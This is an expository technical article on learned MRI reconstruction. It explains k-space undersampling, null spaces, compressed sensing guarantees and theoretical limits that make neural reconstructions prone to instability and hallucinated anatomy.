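# False Anatomy in Learned MRI Reconstruction, and What It Shows About Learned Models Outside Their Training Data

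## How MRI builds an image from frequency data, and what a faster scan leaves out

Magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) uses a strong magnetic field and radio pulses to picture the soft tissue of the body. A standard brain examination takes 20 to 30 minutes and a whole-body examination 45 to 90 (Çukur, Dar and colleagues, 2025, *A Tutorial on MRI Reconstruction*). The patient has to lie still throughout, since movement spoils the image. Engineers have therefore long looked for ways to measure less and compute the rest, and over the past decade neural networks trained on earlier scans have done a growing share of that computing. The resulting images are usually sharp and clean, but they can also show anatomy the patient does not have, or omit anatomy the patient does have, with no visible sign of the error. This can happen partly because an MRI scanner records frequency data, from which the image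 has to be computed.

### k-space and the cost of each line

The scanner's magnet aligns the magnetization of hydrogen nuclei in the body, and a radio pulse tips it sideways. The tipped magnetization then emits a signal, which receiver coils around the patient pick up. Every point in the imaged slice contributes to that signal at once. To separate the points, the scanner applies additional magnetic fields, called gradients, that make the phase of the signal depend on position. The signal received at any moment is then one value of the Fourier transform of the image:

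M(k) = ∫ m(r) e^(−2πi k·r) dr

Here m(r), the image to be recovered, is the magnetization at position r, and k is a spatial frequency. The Fourier transform describes an image as a sum of broad and fine striped patterns, and M(k) gives the strength and offset of one pattern. The grid of all these values is called k-space. Its centre holds overall brightness and broad shapes, and its outer parts hold edges and fine texture. When the scanner has filled the whole grid, the data almost completely determine the image, which an inverse Fourier transform computes.

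Filling the grid takes time because the scanner reads it line by line. Reading one line takes milliseconds, but moving to another usually requires another pulse and another wait while the magnetization recovers. In the simplest scans, the total time is the number of lines multiplied by the repetition time between pulses, so 256 lines at two seconds each take about eight and a half minutes, and 64 lines take just over two. (Many scans collect several lines per pulse, which shortens both times proportionally.) Measuring fewer points along each line does not save time, as Haller (2025) notes in *The current status of AI-accelerated MRI techniques in clinical use*, so a faster scan of this kind has to drop whole lines.

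Skipping k-space lines to shorten a scan is called undersampling. The acceleration factor is the factor by which the number of measured lines is reduced, so a 4× scan omits three lines in four. The simplest reconstruction fills the gaps with zeros and applies the inverse Fourier transform. The resulting zero-filled image shows aliasing, because the spacing between k-space lines sets the width of the region that the scan can depict without overlap, and doubling the spacing halves that width. If the scanner skips every second line of a head scan, the zero-filled image contains two equally bright heads, one displaced by half the height of the picture and wrapped around its edge. At 4×, with evenly spaced lines, it contains four. Skipping lines at random smears the copies into something closer to noise. Compressed sensing uses this effect to reconstruct the image by seeking the sparsest one that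 fits the data.

### The measurement model

Clinical scanners use many receiver coils at once, and each coil responds most strongly to the tissue nearest to it. Darestani, Chaudhari and Heckel (2021), in *Measuring Robustness in Deep Learning Based Compressive Sensing*, write the measurements of coil i as

y_i = M F S_i x + noise, for i = 1, …, n_c

The image x is a list of N complex numbers, one per pixel. The sensitivity map S_i multiplies each pixel by the strength of coil i's response there. The two-dimensional discrete Fourier transform F converts the weighted image to k-space, and the mask M keeps the k-space points on the measured lines and discards the others. The remaining values, plus noise, are the coil's data y_i. Stacking the equations for all n_c coils gives y = Ax + noise, where the sampling operator A combines the mask, the Fourier transform and the sensitivities.

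Several coils can make up for some of the missing lines. At 2× with regular skipping, each pixel in a coil's aliased image is a weighted sum of two true pixels, and the weights differ between coils. Two coils therefore give two equations for two unknowns. Parallel imaging, the standard technique based on this idea, supports the acceleration factors of 2 to 4 common in current clinical protocols. Acceleration is limited because neighbouring coils respond in similar ways, so their equations are similar and solving them magnifies the noise.

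### Four pixels and one missing frequency

Heckel, Jacob and colleagues (2024) note in *Deep learning for accelerated and robust MRI reconstruction* that the operator A is often rank-deficient at high acceleration. Some changes to the image then have no effect on the measurements. The set of all such changes is the null space of A. Bhadra, Kelkar and colleagues (2020), in *On hallucinations in tomographic image reconstruction*, call these changes "invisible" to the imaging system.

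An image of four pixels in a row is enough for an example. Let the pixel values be real numbers (a, b, c, d), measured without noise by a single coil that responds equally to all four pixels. The Fourier transform of this image has a constant part a + b + c + d, a slow wave (a − c) − i(b − d), and an alternating part a − b + c − d. Because the image is real, the fourth value is the complex conjugate of the slow wave and adds no information. Suppose the scanner skips the alternating frequency to save time.

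| Image | Constant part (measured) | Slow wave (measured) | Alternating part (not measured) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 1, 0) | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| (0, 1, 0, 1) | 2 | 0 | −2 |
| (½, ½, ½, ½) | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, −1, 1, −1) | 0 | 0 | 4 |

The first two images have identical measurements, although each is bright where the other is dark. Their difference, (1, −1, 1, −1), produces zeros in both measured columns and spans the null space, so adding any multiple of it to any image leaves the measurements unchanged. Zero-filling returns the flat grey image in the third row, which also fits the measurements exactly but has no stripes.

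Suppose a reconstruction method, trained only on images that look like (1, 0, 1, 0), returns (1, 0, 1, 0) when given the measurements 2 and 0. If the correct image is (0, 1, 0, 1), every pixel is wrong, yet the output matches the measurements exactly. A match to within the noise is called data consistency. Repeating the scan and averaging would not reveal the error, because each repeat would skip the same frequency.

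A second coil can distinguish the two images. If its sensitivities are (1, 1, ½, ½), the slow-wave measurement is ½ for the first image and −½i for the second. But if its sensitivities are (1, 1, 0.98, 0.98), almost the same as the first coil's, the measurements are 0.02 and −0.02i, and noise of a few percent hides the difference. The ambiguity then remains in practice, even though the null space is strictly speaking empty. Bhadra and colleagues therefore define a generalized null space, which also includes image components whose effect on the data is too weak for a stable estimate. This definition is more useful for real scanners with a dozen or more coils.

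### How neural networks fill the gap

Something other than the measurements has to select one image from the many that fit. Many methods can be written as the minimization of

‖Ax − y‖² + λR(x)

where the first term penalizes disagreement with the data and the second, the prior, penalizes images that look wrong. λ sets the balance. Compressed sensing uses a prior that a person wrote down in advance. Learned methods take theirs from previous scans. In the usual set-up, researchers collect pairs of undersampled measurements and full-scan images, and adjust the network's parameters until its outputs lie close to the full-scan images on average.

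AUTOMAP, an early design, maps k-space data directly to an image. It has a fully connected layer, in which every input value influences every output value, followed by convolutional layers that work on small neighbourhoods. The network has to learn the Fourier transform from examples because it isn't programmed in. Heckel and colleagues show a case from a very weak 6.5-millitesla scanner where AUTOMAP removed a hardware-caused streak that the ordinary inverse transform had left in the image. The drawback is size, since a single fully connected layer from a 256 × 256 grid to an image of the same dimensions needs over four billion weights.

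In the clean-up approach, the ordinary transform first produces the aliased, zero-filled image, and a network then converts it into a clean one. The network is usually a U-Net, a convolutional network that shrinks the image through successive layers to gather context and then enlarges it again, with direct connections that carry fine detail from the shrinking layers to the enlarging ones. The method is quick because it needs only one pass through the network. In its basic form, though, it doesn't compare the output with the measurements afterwards, so the clean image may contradict data that the scanner recorded.

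Unrolled networks build that comparison in. They take an iterative algorithm for the minimization above, fix the number of steps, and put a small network into each step. In the variational network, the best-known example, one step reads

x_{t+1} = x_t − η_t Aᴴ(A x_t − y) + CNN_t(x_t)

where Aᴴ is the conjugate transpose of A, η_t is a learned step size and CNN_t is a convolutional network. The middle term pulls the image back towards the measurements. It is worth seeing what this term cannot do. Anything of the form Aᴴ(…) is orthogonal to the null space of A, and so is the starting image Aᴴy. The data-consistency steps therefore never touch the null-space part of the image, and whatever the finished picture contains there came from the convolutional networks. In the four-pixel example, no number of steps would correct the stripes. Unrolled networks are still among the most accurate methods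 available, and Heckel and colleagues rank them among the best performers.

In a generative adversarial network, one network, the generator, produces images, and a second, the discriminator, learns to distinguish them from real ones. Each improves against the other until the generator's images pass as real. For MRI, the generator can take the zero-filled image as its input. It can also learn to produce MR images in general, after which a search finds a generated image that fits the patient's data. This training rewards realism, but a realistic image may not match the measurements, so several designs add a projection onto the measured data or an extra consistency term.

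Diffusion models also learn what MR images look like. During training, a computer adds increasing amounts of random noise to full-scan images, and a network learns to remove it in small steps. Reconstruction starts from pure noise and removes it step by step, correcting the image towards the measured k-space values between steps. Because training uses only full-scan images, the same network can work with any sampling mask. Repeated runs from different starting noise produce a range of candidate images. Diffusion models are slow, however. Çukur and colleagues list susceptibility to hallucinations as a drawback of generative methods and describe these methods as mostly still in basic research.

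Hospitals already use learned reconstruction on a large scale. The commercial tools in Haller's review typically allow 2× to 4× acceleration for most types of scan and most parts of the body. Some work on k-space data and come built into the scanner; others are separate programs that clean up finished images from any manufacturer's machine. Most appear to have a U-Net at their core, though the companies disclose little. GE HealthCare estimates that over 80 million patients have had scans with its product, AIR Recon DL, since 2020. Subtle Medical, which sells enhancement software for MRI and other scanners, says more than 1,300 scanners worldwide use its technology (Imaging Technology News, *Subtle Medical Gets FDA Clearance for CT Image Enhancement Software*, 2026). In April 2026, the US Food and Drug Administration cleared a program called SwiftMR for use on top of the scanner makers' own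 learned reconstruction (Hall, 2026), so a second network may now process an image that a first network has already completed.

### The fastMRI dataset

Much of the research on these networks relies on fastMRI, a public collection of raw k-space data released in 2018. Darestani and colleagues describe it as containing fully sampled measurements of knees, taken with 15 coils, and of brains, taken with varying numbers of coils. Each scan comes with a reference image, made by applying the inverse Fourier transform to each coil's data and combining the resulting images pixel by pixel as the square root of the sum of squares. Because the k-space data are complete, researchers can imitate a fast scan by using a mask to delete lines, at random or at regular intervals, and compare a network's output with the reference. Public competitions in 2019 and 2020 also used the dataset, and networks trained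 end to end on pairs of undersampled data and reference images took the top places.

The reference is itself a reconstruction and contains noise from a real scan, so it approximates the patient's anatomy very well but not exactly. The fast scan is simulated by discarding some of the measured lines. The test therefore doesn't include patient movement during a truly shorter scan, or the changes in contrast that can occur when a technician speeds up a sequence.

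### Hallucination, instability and distribution shift

A hallucination is a realistic-looking error in a reconstruction. It may add a structure that the patient doesn't have or erase one that the patient does have. Haller uses the word in both senses for lesions, while Çukur and colleagues write of "leakage" and "loss" of features. *On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems* (Iagaru, Gottschling and colleagues, 2026) gives a mathematical definition. Let x be the true image and x_det a detail. A method hallucinates x_det, at size η, if x + x_det would be a realistic image and the method, given measurements of x over a specified set of noise values, returns images within η of x + x_det and at least η away from x. For at least one of those noise values, it must return x + x_det exactly. Adding x_det can also mean removing a structure from x, so the definition covers erasure too.

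*Triggering hallucinations in model-based MRI reconstruction via adversarial perturbations* (Buğday, 2026) reproduces published examples of an added structure and a missing one. In the first, a reconstructed brain image has an extra sulcus, a groove in the cortex, that the original does not show. In the second, a tear in the meniscus, the cartilage pad of the knee, is missing. Cortical grooves and intact menisci are ordinary anatomy, so a reader would have no reason to doubt either image.

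A reconstruction method is unstable if a small change in its input causes a large change in the image. Bhadra and colleagues call a method stable if the distance between two reconstructions is at most α times the distance between the two sets of measurements, with α not too large. Darestani and colleagues took ten knee scans from fastMRI and searched, for each scan and method, for the small addition to the k-space data that would most degrade the reconstruction. These additions degraded the reconstructions from a U-Net and a variational network, and compressed sensing also did worse when the search targeted it. The scans came from the same collection as the networks' training data, so unfamiliar anatomy or equipment cannot explain the damage.

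Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. The failure is the loss of accuracy that results. Darestani and colleagues tested this by applying methods trained or tuned on fastMRI knee scans to knee scans from Stanford that were acquired differently. All the methods lost similar amounts of accuracy. The researchers changed only the dataset, keeping the anatomy the same, and did not search for a harmful perturbation.

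These failures can occur separately. The four-pixel method that always returns (1, 0, 1, 0) is completely stable, because small changes in the data don't change its output, but it hallucinates whenever the patient is (0, 1, 0, 1). An unstable method may produce streaks when the data is perturbed, which makes it unreliable, but if no radiologist would mistake the streaks for tissue, they are not a hallucination. A shift may only blur the image. The remedies also differ. Training on Stanford knees might well recover the accuracy lost there, but the frequency skipped in the four-pixel scan stays unmeasured no matter how many scans are in the training set.

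Instability and hallucination can also occur together. Buğday's experiments search for small perturbations that make a U-Net and a variational network hallucinate on fastMRI scans, so the false details they produce result from instability. Iagaru and colleagues add another problem, performance volatility, in which a method does well on one scan and badly on another that looks much the same. An error in a clinical image may therefore have any of several causes, and it is seldom possible to tell which from the image alone.

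## What compressed sensing guarantees, and under which conditions

Compressed sensing also selects one image from the many that fit the measurements, but its prior can be written on one line. Mathematicians can therefore prove when the selected image is correct and how large the error can be when it is not. The original proofs rely on conditions that do not hold for MRI.

### Sparsity and the ℓ₁ program

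A wavelet transform describes an image as a sum of small patterns, each with its own position and size. The simplest version, the Haar transform, uses only sums and differences. It turns four pixels (a, b, c, d) into four coefficients:

(a + b + c + d)/2, (a + b − c − d)/2, (a − b)/√2, (c − d)/√2

The image (6, 6, 2, 2) becomes (8, 4, 0, 0). The last two coefficients are zero because each half of the image is uniform. A list with at most s nonzero entries is called s-sparse, so this one is 2-sparse. In a real scan, uniform tissue likewise produces coefficients near zero and edges produce large ones, so a small fraction of the coefficients accounts for most of the image. In *Compressed Sensing MRI*, Lustig, Donoho and colleagues list this compressibility as one of the two key requirements for compressed sensing that MRI meets.

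Let x now stand for the list of N coefficients, and let A include the step from coefficients to image, so that y = Ax + noise still holds. If the noise has size at most η, compressed sensing solves

minimise ‖z‖₁ subject to ‖Az − y‖₂ ≤ η

Here z runs over all candidate lists. The data consistency constraint requires that the square root of the summed squared mismatches not exceed the noise. The ℓ₁ norm ‖z‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the entries. Counting nonzero entries would express sparsity more directly, but minimising that count is NP-hard (Mendelson, Rauhut and Ward, 2016, *Improved bounds for sparse recovery from subsampled random convolutions*), so no known algorithm does it efficiently in general. Computers can minimise the ℓ₁ norm quickly, and under the right conditions the answer is the same.

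### When the null space does no harm

Suppose there is no noise and x is nonzero only on a set S of s positions. The program can return a different list x + v only if v lies in the null space of A and ‖x + v‖₁ is no larger than ‖x‖₁. On S, adding v lowers the norm by at most ‖v_S‖₁, the sum of the absolute values of v there. Everywhere else x is zero, so v raises the norm by the full ‖v_Sᶜ‖₁. The program therefore returns x, and nothing else, whenever

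‖v_S‖₁ < ‖v_Sᶜ‖₁

for every nonzero v in the null space. A matrix for which this holds on every set of s positions has the null space property, and *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) uses this short argument to derive exact recovery of all s-sparse lists.

In the four-pixel scan that skips the alternating frequency, the null space consists of the multiples of (1, −1, 1, −1). Let the pixels be the sparse list, with no wavelet step. Any one entry of (1, −1, 1, −1) has size 1 and the sizes of the other three add up to 3, so the condition holds for s = 1. If the true image is (1, 0, 0, 0), every image that fits the data has the form (1 + t, −t, t, −t), and its ℓ₁ norm is at least 1 + 2|t|. The minimum is therefore at t = 0, which gives the correct image. Zero-filling would return (¾, ¼, −¼, ¼).

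The guarantee fails for images with two bright pixels, because any two entries of the null-space pattern have the same total absolute value as the other two. The images (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 0, 1) both have norm 2, and so does every mixture of them, including the flat grey image. The result depends on the algorithm and its starting point. The program still recovers some pairs, such as (1, 1, 0, 0), because every other image that fits the measurements has the form (1 + t, 1 − t, t, −t), with norm at least 2 + 2|t|. The null space property must hold for every arrangement of s pixels, so some reconstructions can still succeed when it fails.

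### The recovery bound

Real coefficient lists are only approximately sparse, and real data are noisy. The robust null space property allows for both. Mendelson and colleagues define it with two constants, ν between 0 and 1 and τ above 0, and require

‖v_S‖₂ ≤ (ν/√s) ‖v_Sᶜ‖₁ + τ ‖Av‖₂

for every list v and every set S of at most s positions. If v leaves no trace in the measurements, the last term is zero, and the inequality prevents v from concentrating on a few positions. If v leaves a weak trace, it may concentrate a little more, in proportion to that trace. When A has this property, the solution x̂ of the program satisfies

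‖x̂ − x‖₂ ≤ C₁ σ_s(x)₁/√s + C₂ η

The left side is the total error, the square root of the summed squared differences. On the right, σ_s(x)₁ is the sum of the absolute values of all but the s largest coefficients of x. It is zero when x is s-sparse and grows with the detail that s coefficients cannot describe. The second term is proportional to the noise. If both σ_s(x)₁ and η are zero, recovery is exact.

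The constants can be C₁ = 2(1 + ν)²/(1 − ν) and C₂ = 2(3 + ν)τ/(1 − ν). (The published theorem omits both factors of 2, but the argument is valid only with them.) For one bright pixel in the four-pixel scan, ν = ⅓ is enough, which makes C₁ about 5.3. At ν = 0.9, C₁ is about 72. For two bright pixels, ν would have to equal 1, which makes both constants infinite.

In *Stable Signal Recovery from Incomplete and Inaccurate Measurements*, Candes, Romberg and Tao (2005) proved an early form of the bound under a stronger condition, the restricted isometry property, which requires A to roughly preserve the length of every sparse list. In a favourable case, their constants are about 12 for the noise and 8.8 for the sparsity error. They also argued that no method can do fundamentally better against arbitrary noise, because even someone who knew in advance which coefficients were nonzero would estimate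 their values with an error about as large as the noise.

With a constant of 12, the bound still allows an error large enough to cause a clinical mistake. For a 256 × 256 image with a root-mean-square brightness of 1, and therefore a norm of 256, noise at 1% of the signal gives a bound of about 31. A lesion five pixels square that differs from its surroundings by 0.2 has a norm of 1. It would be obvious in a full scan, where the noise in each pixel is about 0.01, yet erasing it completely would produce an error only about a thirtieth of the bound. Typical errors are much smaller than the bound, but the guarantee applies to the image as a whole and not to any particular structure in it. The guarantee covers noise of every shape, including perturbations chosen to do damage, so it is compatible with Darestani and colleagues' finding that such perturbations degrade compressed sensing too.

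### Sparsity in levels

These guarantees help with a real scan only if its sampling operator has the required property. Matrices with independent Gaussian entries have it, with high probability, once the number of measurements reaches a constant times s ln(eN/s), and Mendelson and colleagues note that no method can recover a signal stably from fewer. For k-space points drawn uniformly at random, a constant times s log²(s) log(N) is enough if the image is sparse in its pixels, meaning that few of them are nonzero. But most anatomical images have nonzero values in most pixels and are sparse only in wavelets.

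*Breaking the Coherence Barrier* (Adcock, Hansen and colleagues, 2017) explains why the standard theory then fails. Coherence, written μ, is the largest squared overlap between a pattern that the scanner measures and a pattern that makes up the image. It lies between 1/N and 1, and the standard estimate of the number of samples needed is μ · N · s · log N, up to a constant. At μ = 1/N, this is little more than s. For Fourier measurements and wavelets, however, μ does not shrink as the image grows, so the estimate requires a full scan. The Haar transform shows why, because its first coefficient, (a + b + c + d)/2, is the constant part of the Fourier transform, apart from scale. No other k-space value contains any information about it, so a random mask that skips this one point loses the image's average brightness. In the paper's test with 5% of the samples, drawing them uniformly at random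 gave an extremely poor image, while concentrating them near the centre of k-space gave a much better one.

They also showed that the number of nonzero coefficients does not by itself determine how well an image can be reconstructed. In their flip test, they reversed the order of an image's wavelet coefficients, simulated the same measurements, reconstructed the coefficients, and undid the reversal. The reversed coefficients are exactly as sparse as the originals, but the reconstruction was substantially worse in every application they tried, including MRI. This also means that the restricted isometry property cannot hold in those applications at realistic settings.

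The four-pixel scan shows the same effect. In Haar coefficients the null-space image (1, −1, 1, −1) is (0, 0, √2, √2), so the skipped frequency affects only the two fine-scale coefficients. The program recovers (8, 4, 0, 0) exactly, because adding any nonzero multiple of the null-space list increases the norm. Reversing the list gives (0, 0, 4, 8), with norm 12. But (0, 0, 0, 4) has the same measurements and norm 4, so the program does not recover the reversed list. In this scan, the program can recover two coarse coefficients but cannot reliably recover even a single fine one.

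Adcock and colleagues therefore replaced the single number s with a list (s₁, …, s_r), one limit for each wavelet scale. This is sparsity in levels. Typical images have many significant coefficients at coarse scales and, relative to the number available, very few at fine ones. The matching strategy, multilevel sampling, divides k-space into bands from the centre outwards, measures the innermost fully and samples the others more and more thinly. Up to logarithmic factors, the number of samples needed in band k is

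m_k ≳ s_k + Σ_{l≠k} β^(−|k−l|) s_l

where β > 1 depends on the wavelet. Each band needs about as many samples as its own scale has significant coefficients, plus a contribution from other scales that fades quickly with distance. MRI researchers had already found by experiment that they should sample the centre densely, and the theorem supplied the explanation. Siemens tested multilevel sampling in a realistic MRI setting and reported much better resolution. Its engineers concluded that for static three-dimensional scans, compressed sensing might be better used to sharpen images than to shorten scans.

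This theorem guarantees only that a random mask will, with high probability, work for one fixed image, whereas a scanner protocol may use the same mask for thousands of patients. *On the absence of the RIP in real-world applications of compressed sensing* (2014) introduced a restricted isometry property in levels to address this. A mask with this property works for every image that is sparse in the required pattern. *Compressed sensing with local structure* (2016) develops near-optimal guarantees of this uniform kind.

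### Blur, residual aliasing and lost detail

When these conditions don't hold, compressed sensing makes errors that follow from how it reconstructs the image. *Sparse MRI* (Lustig, Donoho and Pauly, 2007) describes reconstruction as separating coefficients by size. An irregular sampling mask produces noise-like aliasing, and a threshold keeps the significant coefficients that stand out above it. The threshold removes any coefficient that doesn't stand out, along with the aliasing.

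One version of the program minimises λ‖z‖₁ + ‖Az − y‖₂², where λ sets the strength of the prior. If the scan is complete and the transforms preserve lengths, the solution moves each measured coefficient towards zero by λ/2, or sets it to zero if its magnitude is below λ/2. With λ = 2, a coefficient of 10 becomes 9 and a coefficient of 0.8 becomes 0. Strong edges lose some contrast, and faint detail vanishes. Because fine-scale coefficients tend to be the smallest, the image looks blurred. Lowering λ preserves more detail but also more of the aliasing.

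Someone has to choose λ or the noise limit η, but η is seldom known exactly, and a value tuned on one type of scan may be wrong for another. High acceleration can reduce resolution or the signal-to-noise ratio, according to the teaching site MRI Master, which also shows liver images with compressed-sensing artefacts. Real scanners read k-space in lines, whereas the basic theorems assume that individual points are sampled. Adcock and colleagues point to later extensions of the theory that cover sampling in blocks, which suits MRI better.

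When an image is blurred, the radiologist can see that something is missing. Smoothing away a small lesion is more dangerous, because the region may then look like healthy tissue. Networks also erase details in this way. A sparse prior contains no information about anatomy, so it is less likely to produce a convincing false detail, such as an extra cortical groove or an intact meniscus. But compressed sensing can still return the wrong pattern, as the tie between (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 0, 1) shows.

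### Networks that exist but that no algorithm can compute

Sparsity is a crude description of a brain or a knee, and a network trained on scans could in principle use a much better one. Neural networks can approximate any continuous function as closely as desired, so if a stable and accurate reconstruction method exists, so does a network that approximates it. But Colbrook, Antun and Hansen (2022) proved in *The difficulty of computing stable and accurate neural networks* that training may be unable to find that network.

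They studied networks that should output the solutions of ℓ₁ programs like those above. The training data consist of measurements, solutions and the matrix A, all available to any finite precision an algorithm asks for, but never exactly. Their first theorem states that a network with the correct outputs always exists. The second concerns what an algorithm can compute. For any whole number K above 2, they constructed a class of problems with these properties:

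- No algorithm can produce a network accurate to K digits. Randomised algorithms, which include the usual training methods, cannot do so with a probability above one half.
- An algorithm can reach K − 1 digits, but no fixed amount of training data is always enough.
- An algorithm can reach K − 2 digits from a limited number of examples, which can be as low as one.

The problems are well-conditioned by the usual numerical measures, so ordinary sensitivity to rounding is not the cause. The four-pixel tie suggests what can go wrong. Suppose the null-space pattern were (1, −1−ε, 1, −1−ε) for some tiny ε, and the data came from (1, 0, 1, 0). The program returns (1, 0, 1, 0) if ε is positive and almost exactly (0, 1, 0, 1) if ε is negative. An algorithm that has read A only to a precision coarser than ε cannot determine which answer is correct, and however many digits it reads before stopping,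 ε may be too small for that precision.

Colbrook and colleagues tested the prediction on small problems with 20 unknowns and 19 measurements, training two kinds of network on 8,000 examples. For K = 3, the networks' errors were about 0.003 and 0.0026, above the 0.001 that three digits require. Making the input a million times more precise did not reduce the errors.

The theorem refutes the argument that training can find a good network because one exists. It does not show that training fails for MRI, since the classes were built to be hard and none is a collection of MRI scans. With K = 3, even an accuracy of 0.01 can require unlimited data, and errors of that size matter for images.

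### FIRENETs

The same paper gives conditions under which an algorithm does succeed. If A satisfies a version of the robust null space property for sparsity in levels, and the property's constants are known, an algorithm can construct a network with bounded error. The error is at most the sum of two terms, one proportional to the noise plus the distance from sparsity, and one that shrinks exponentially with the number of layers. Colbrook and colleagues call these networks FIRENETs, for fast iterative restarted networks. For Fourier measurements and Haar wavelets, they proved that a suitable random mask gives A this property with high probability if the number of samples is at least the total sparsity times a logarithmic factor.

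In tests, researchers searched for small perturbations that would ruin the reconstruction. AUTOMAP's image of a brain became completely deformed. A FIRENET's image stayed stable under perturbations at least as large, although they had tuned the search much harder against it. In a second experiment, they added a small line of text to an image made of ellipses. A U-Net trained without noise reproduced the text but was unstable, and one trained with noise was stable but washed the text out almost entirely. The FIRENET was stable and kept the text.

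A FIRENET is a neural network built by unrolling an algorithm for an ℓ₁ program. Its construction uses A, the sparsity levels and a few constants, but no patient scans. It therefore has the same guarantee as compressed sensing and the same limits. An image that is not sparse in wavelets still has a large σ term, and the lesion in the earlier calculation is no better protected than it is under standard compressed sensing.

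### Guarantees for networks that learn from scans

Researchers often prove convergence for networks that learn what images look like. *LAMA-Net* (2025), for example, presents a convergent architecture that works on both the measurements and the image. Convergence means that the successive steps settle on a result, which rules out some erratic behaviour but does not guarantee that the result is the right image.

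*Physics Matters in PnP* (2026) goes further and bounds the distance to the true image. It analyzes plug-and-play methods, which alternate between a correction towards the measurements and a denoiser that replaces the explicit prior. The analysis begins with the denoiser that has the smallest mean squared error on a set of sample images. This denoiser has a recovery guarantee but is infeasible to compute for large sample sets and large images. The paper then replaces it with a neural network and derives a recovery bound for the resulting method. A good denoiser here must leave images from the assumed model almost unchanged, and do so stably. Under assumptions about the set of images, the theorem establishes that a suitable network exists for any chosen accuracy. It does not establish whether training on a finite collection of scans would find that network.

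## Why missing measurements limit every reconstruction method

A recovery guarantee puts an upper limit on a method's error, but missing measurements also put a lower limit on it. A one-line proof shows that this lower limit applies to compressed sensing, neural networks and any method invented later.

### Half the distance between two images

Let x and x′ be two realistic images with the same measurements. A reconstruction method receives only the measurements, so it returns the same image x̂ in both cases. The distance from x to x′ cannot be greater than the distance from x to x̂ plus the distance from x̂ to x′:

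‖x − x′‖ ≤ ‖x − x̂‖ + ‖x̂ − x′‖

At least one term on the right must therefore be ‖x − x′‖/2 or more. In the four-pixel scan, the striped images (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 0, 1) are a distance of 2 apart, so every method has an error of at least 1 on at least one of them. The flat grey image (½, ½, ½, ½) has an error of exactly 1 on both. Returning one of the striped images gives an error of 0 if the guess is right and 2 if it is wrong.

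Noise brings more pairs under the limit. If the noise can have any value up to size ε, two images can produce the same data whenever ‖A(x − x′)‖ is below 2ε, because the noise in the two scans can make up the difference. The feasible set for a given measurement contains every realistic image that could have produced it. The diameter of this set is the greatest distance between any two of its members, and the worst-case kernel size is the largest diameter over all possible measurements. ("Kernel" is another word for null space.)

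Gottschling, Campodonico and colleagues (2023) proved in *On the existence of optimal set-valued decoders and their accuracy bounds* that the best achievable worst-case error lies between half the kernel size and the full kernel size. The argument above gives the lower bound. The upper bound holds because a method can always return some member of the feasible set, and no other member is further away than the set's diameter. Earlier work called the kernel size the diameter of information.

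By the same theorem, the method with the smallest worst-case error returns the image whose greatest distance to any member of the feasible set is as small as possible, which is roughly the centre of the set. That image need not be realistic. In the four-pixel scan it is the grey image, although every possible patient has stripes. A method that always returns a realistic image may have an error as large as the set's full diameter. Returning several candidates does not reduce the worst-case error, since Gottschling and colleagues count the worst candidate, but seeing both striped patterns would show a radiologist that the data allow either.

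These limits depend on which images count as possible. If the only possible images are four-pixel images with a single bright pixel, compressed sensing recovers them exactly, and the kernel size without noise is zero. A learned prior also narrows the set of possible images, but the set must still cover the anatomy that patients actually have, including lesions that the scan misses.

### Accuracy on similar data makes a method unstable

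With several coils, two different images can produce measurements that are almost, but not exactly, the same. A method can then tell the images apart only by reacting strongly to tiny differences in the measurements. *The Troublesome Kernel* (Gottschling, Antun and colleagues, 2025) derives how strong that reaction must be.

Suppose a method recovers both x and x′ to within η, and ‖A(x − x′)‖ ≤ η. The two outputs are then at least ‖x − x′‖ − 2η apart, while the two inputs are at most η apart. The Lipschitz constant L of a method is the largest ratio of a change in its output to the change in its input that caused it. So

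L ≥ (‖x − x′‖ − 2η)/η

In the four-pixel scan with two nearly identical coils, where the second coil has sensitivities (1, 1, 0.98, 0.98), the measurements of the two striped images differ by about 0.028. A method that recovers both images to within 0.03 must have a Lipschitz constant of at least (2 − 0.06)/0.03, or about 65. An error of 0.028 in the measurements can then make the method return one pattern instead of the other.

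Making the method stable makes it inaccurate again. For a method with Lipschitz constant L, the distance ‖x − x′‖ is at most the sum of the error on x, the error on x′, and L‖A(x − x′)‖. With L = 1 in the two-coil scan, the error on one of the images is at least (2 − 0.028)/2, or about 0.99. The second coil hardly helps, since the grey image already gives an error of 1.

*The Troublesome Kernel* also proves that these failures, where they occur, are not rare events. This is partly because a continuous method that fails for one value of the noise also fails for all sufficiently similar values, so random noise has some chance of causing the failure without anyone searching for it. That chance depends on the method and the scan.

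Demanding realistic output makes the conflict sharper. *The Perception-Robustness Tradeoff in Deterministic Image Restoration* (2023) considers methods that always return the same image for the same data. It compares the joint distribution of the method's outputs and measurements with that of real images and measurements, and calls the distance between the two W. If the measurements do not determine the image, then

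L ≥ m₁/√W − m₂

where m₁ and m₂ are positive constants that do not depend on the method. As W approaches zero, L grows without limit. The four-pixel scan suggests why. If half of all patients are (1, 0, 1, 0) and half are (0, 1, 0, 1), a method with realistic output should return each pattern half the time. The measurements are the same apart from noise, so a method without randomness of its own can vary its answer only by switching between the patterns on tiny changes in the noise.

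### How a detail moves from one image to another

High accuracy on a single image can be enough to cause a hallucination. Let x be a healthy brain and x + x_det the same brain with a small cyst. Suppose that a method recovers x + x_det correctly under any noise up to size ε, and that the cyst changes the measurements by less than ε. The measurements of the healthy brain then equal those of the brain with the cyst plus a small disturbance, −Ax_det. Because the method is designed to ignore noise of this size, it draws a cyst in the healthy brain. If the method is instead accurate on the healthy brain under the same noise, it erases a real cyst. This effect is known as detail transfer, and *The Troublesome Kernel* gives a theorem of this kind.

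Iagaru and colleagues extended the result to an equivalence for methods whose outputs are realistic and data-consistent. For a size η of at most half the size of the detail, such a method hallucinates x_det on x at that size if and only if it is too accurate on x + x_det, meaning that its error there is at most η for every noise value in a corresponding set and zero for at least one of them. This is useful in practice because researchers can test accuracy on x + x_det without knowing what the patient really looks like. Iagaru and colleagues also proved that a data-consistent method can hallucinate a detail only if the detail changes the measurements by no more than 2ε. If the method's outputs are also realistic, the detail cannot be larger than the kernel size.

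Under some conditions hallucination is certain. Suppose a method returns one image z for each measurement, and z is both realistic and data-consistent, so it belongs to the feasible set. If every member of the set lay within distance r of z, the set's diameter could not exceed 2r. So for any η below half the diameter, some member x is more than η away from z. If x is the patient's true image, the method adds the false detail z − x. The theorem extends this to methods that return several images, provided the images are close together.

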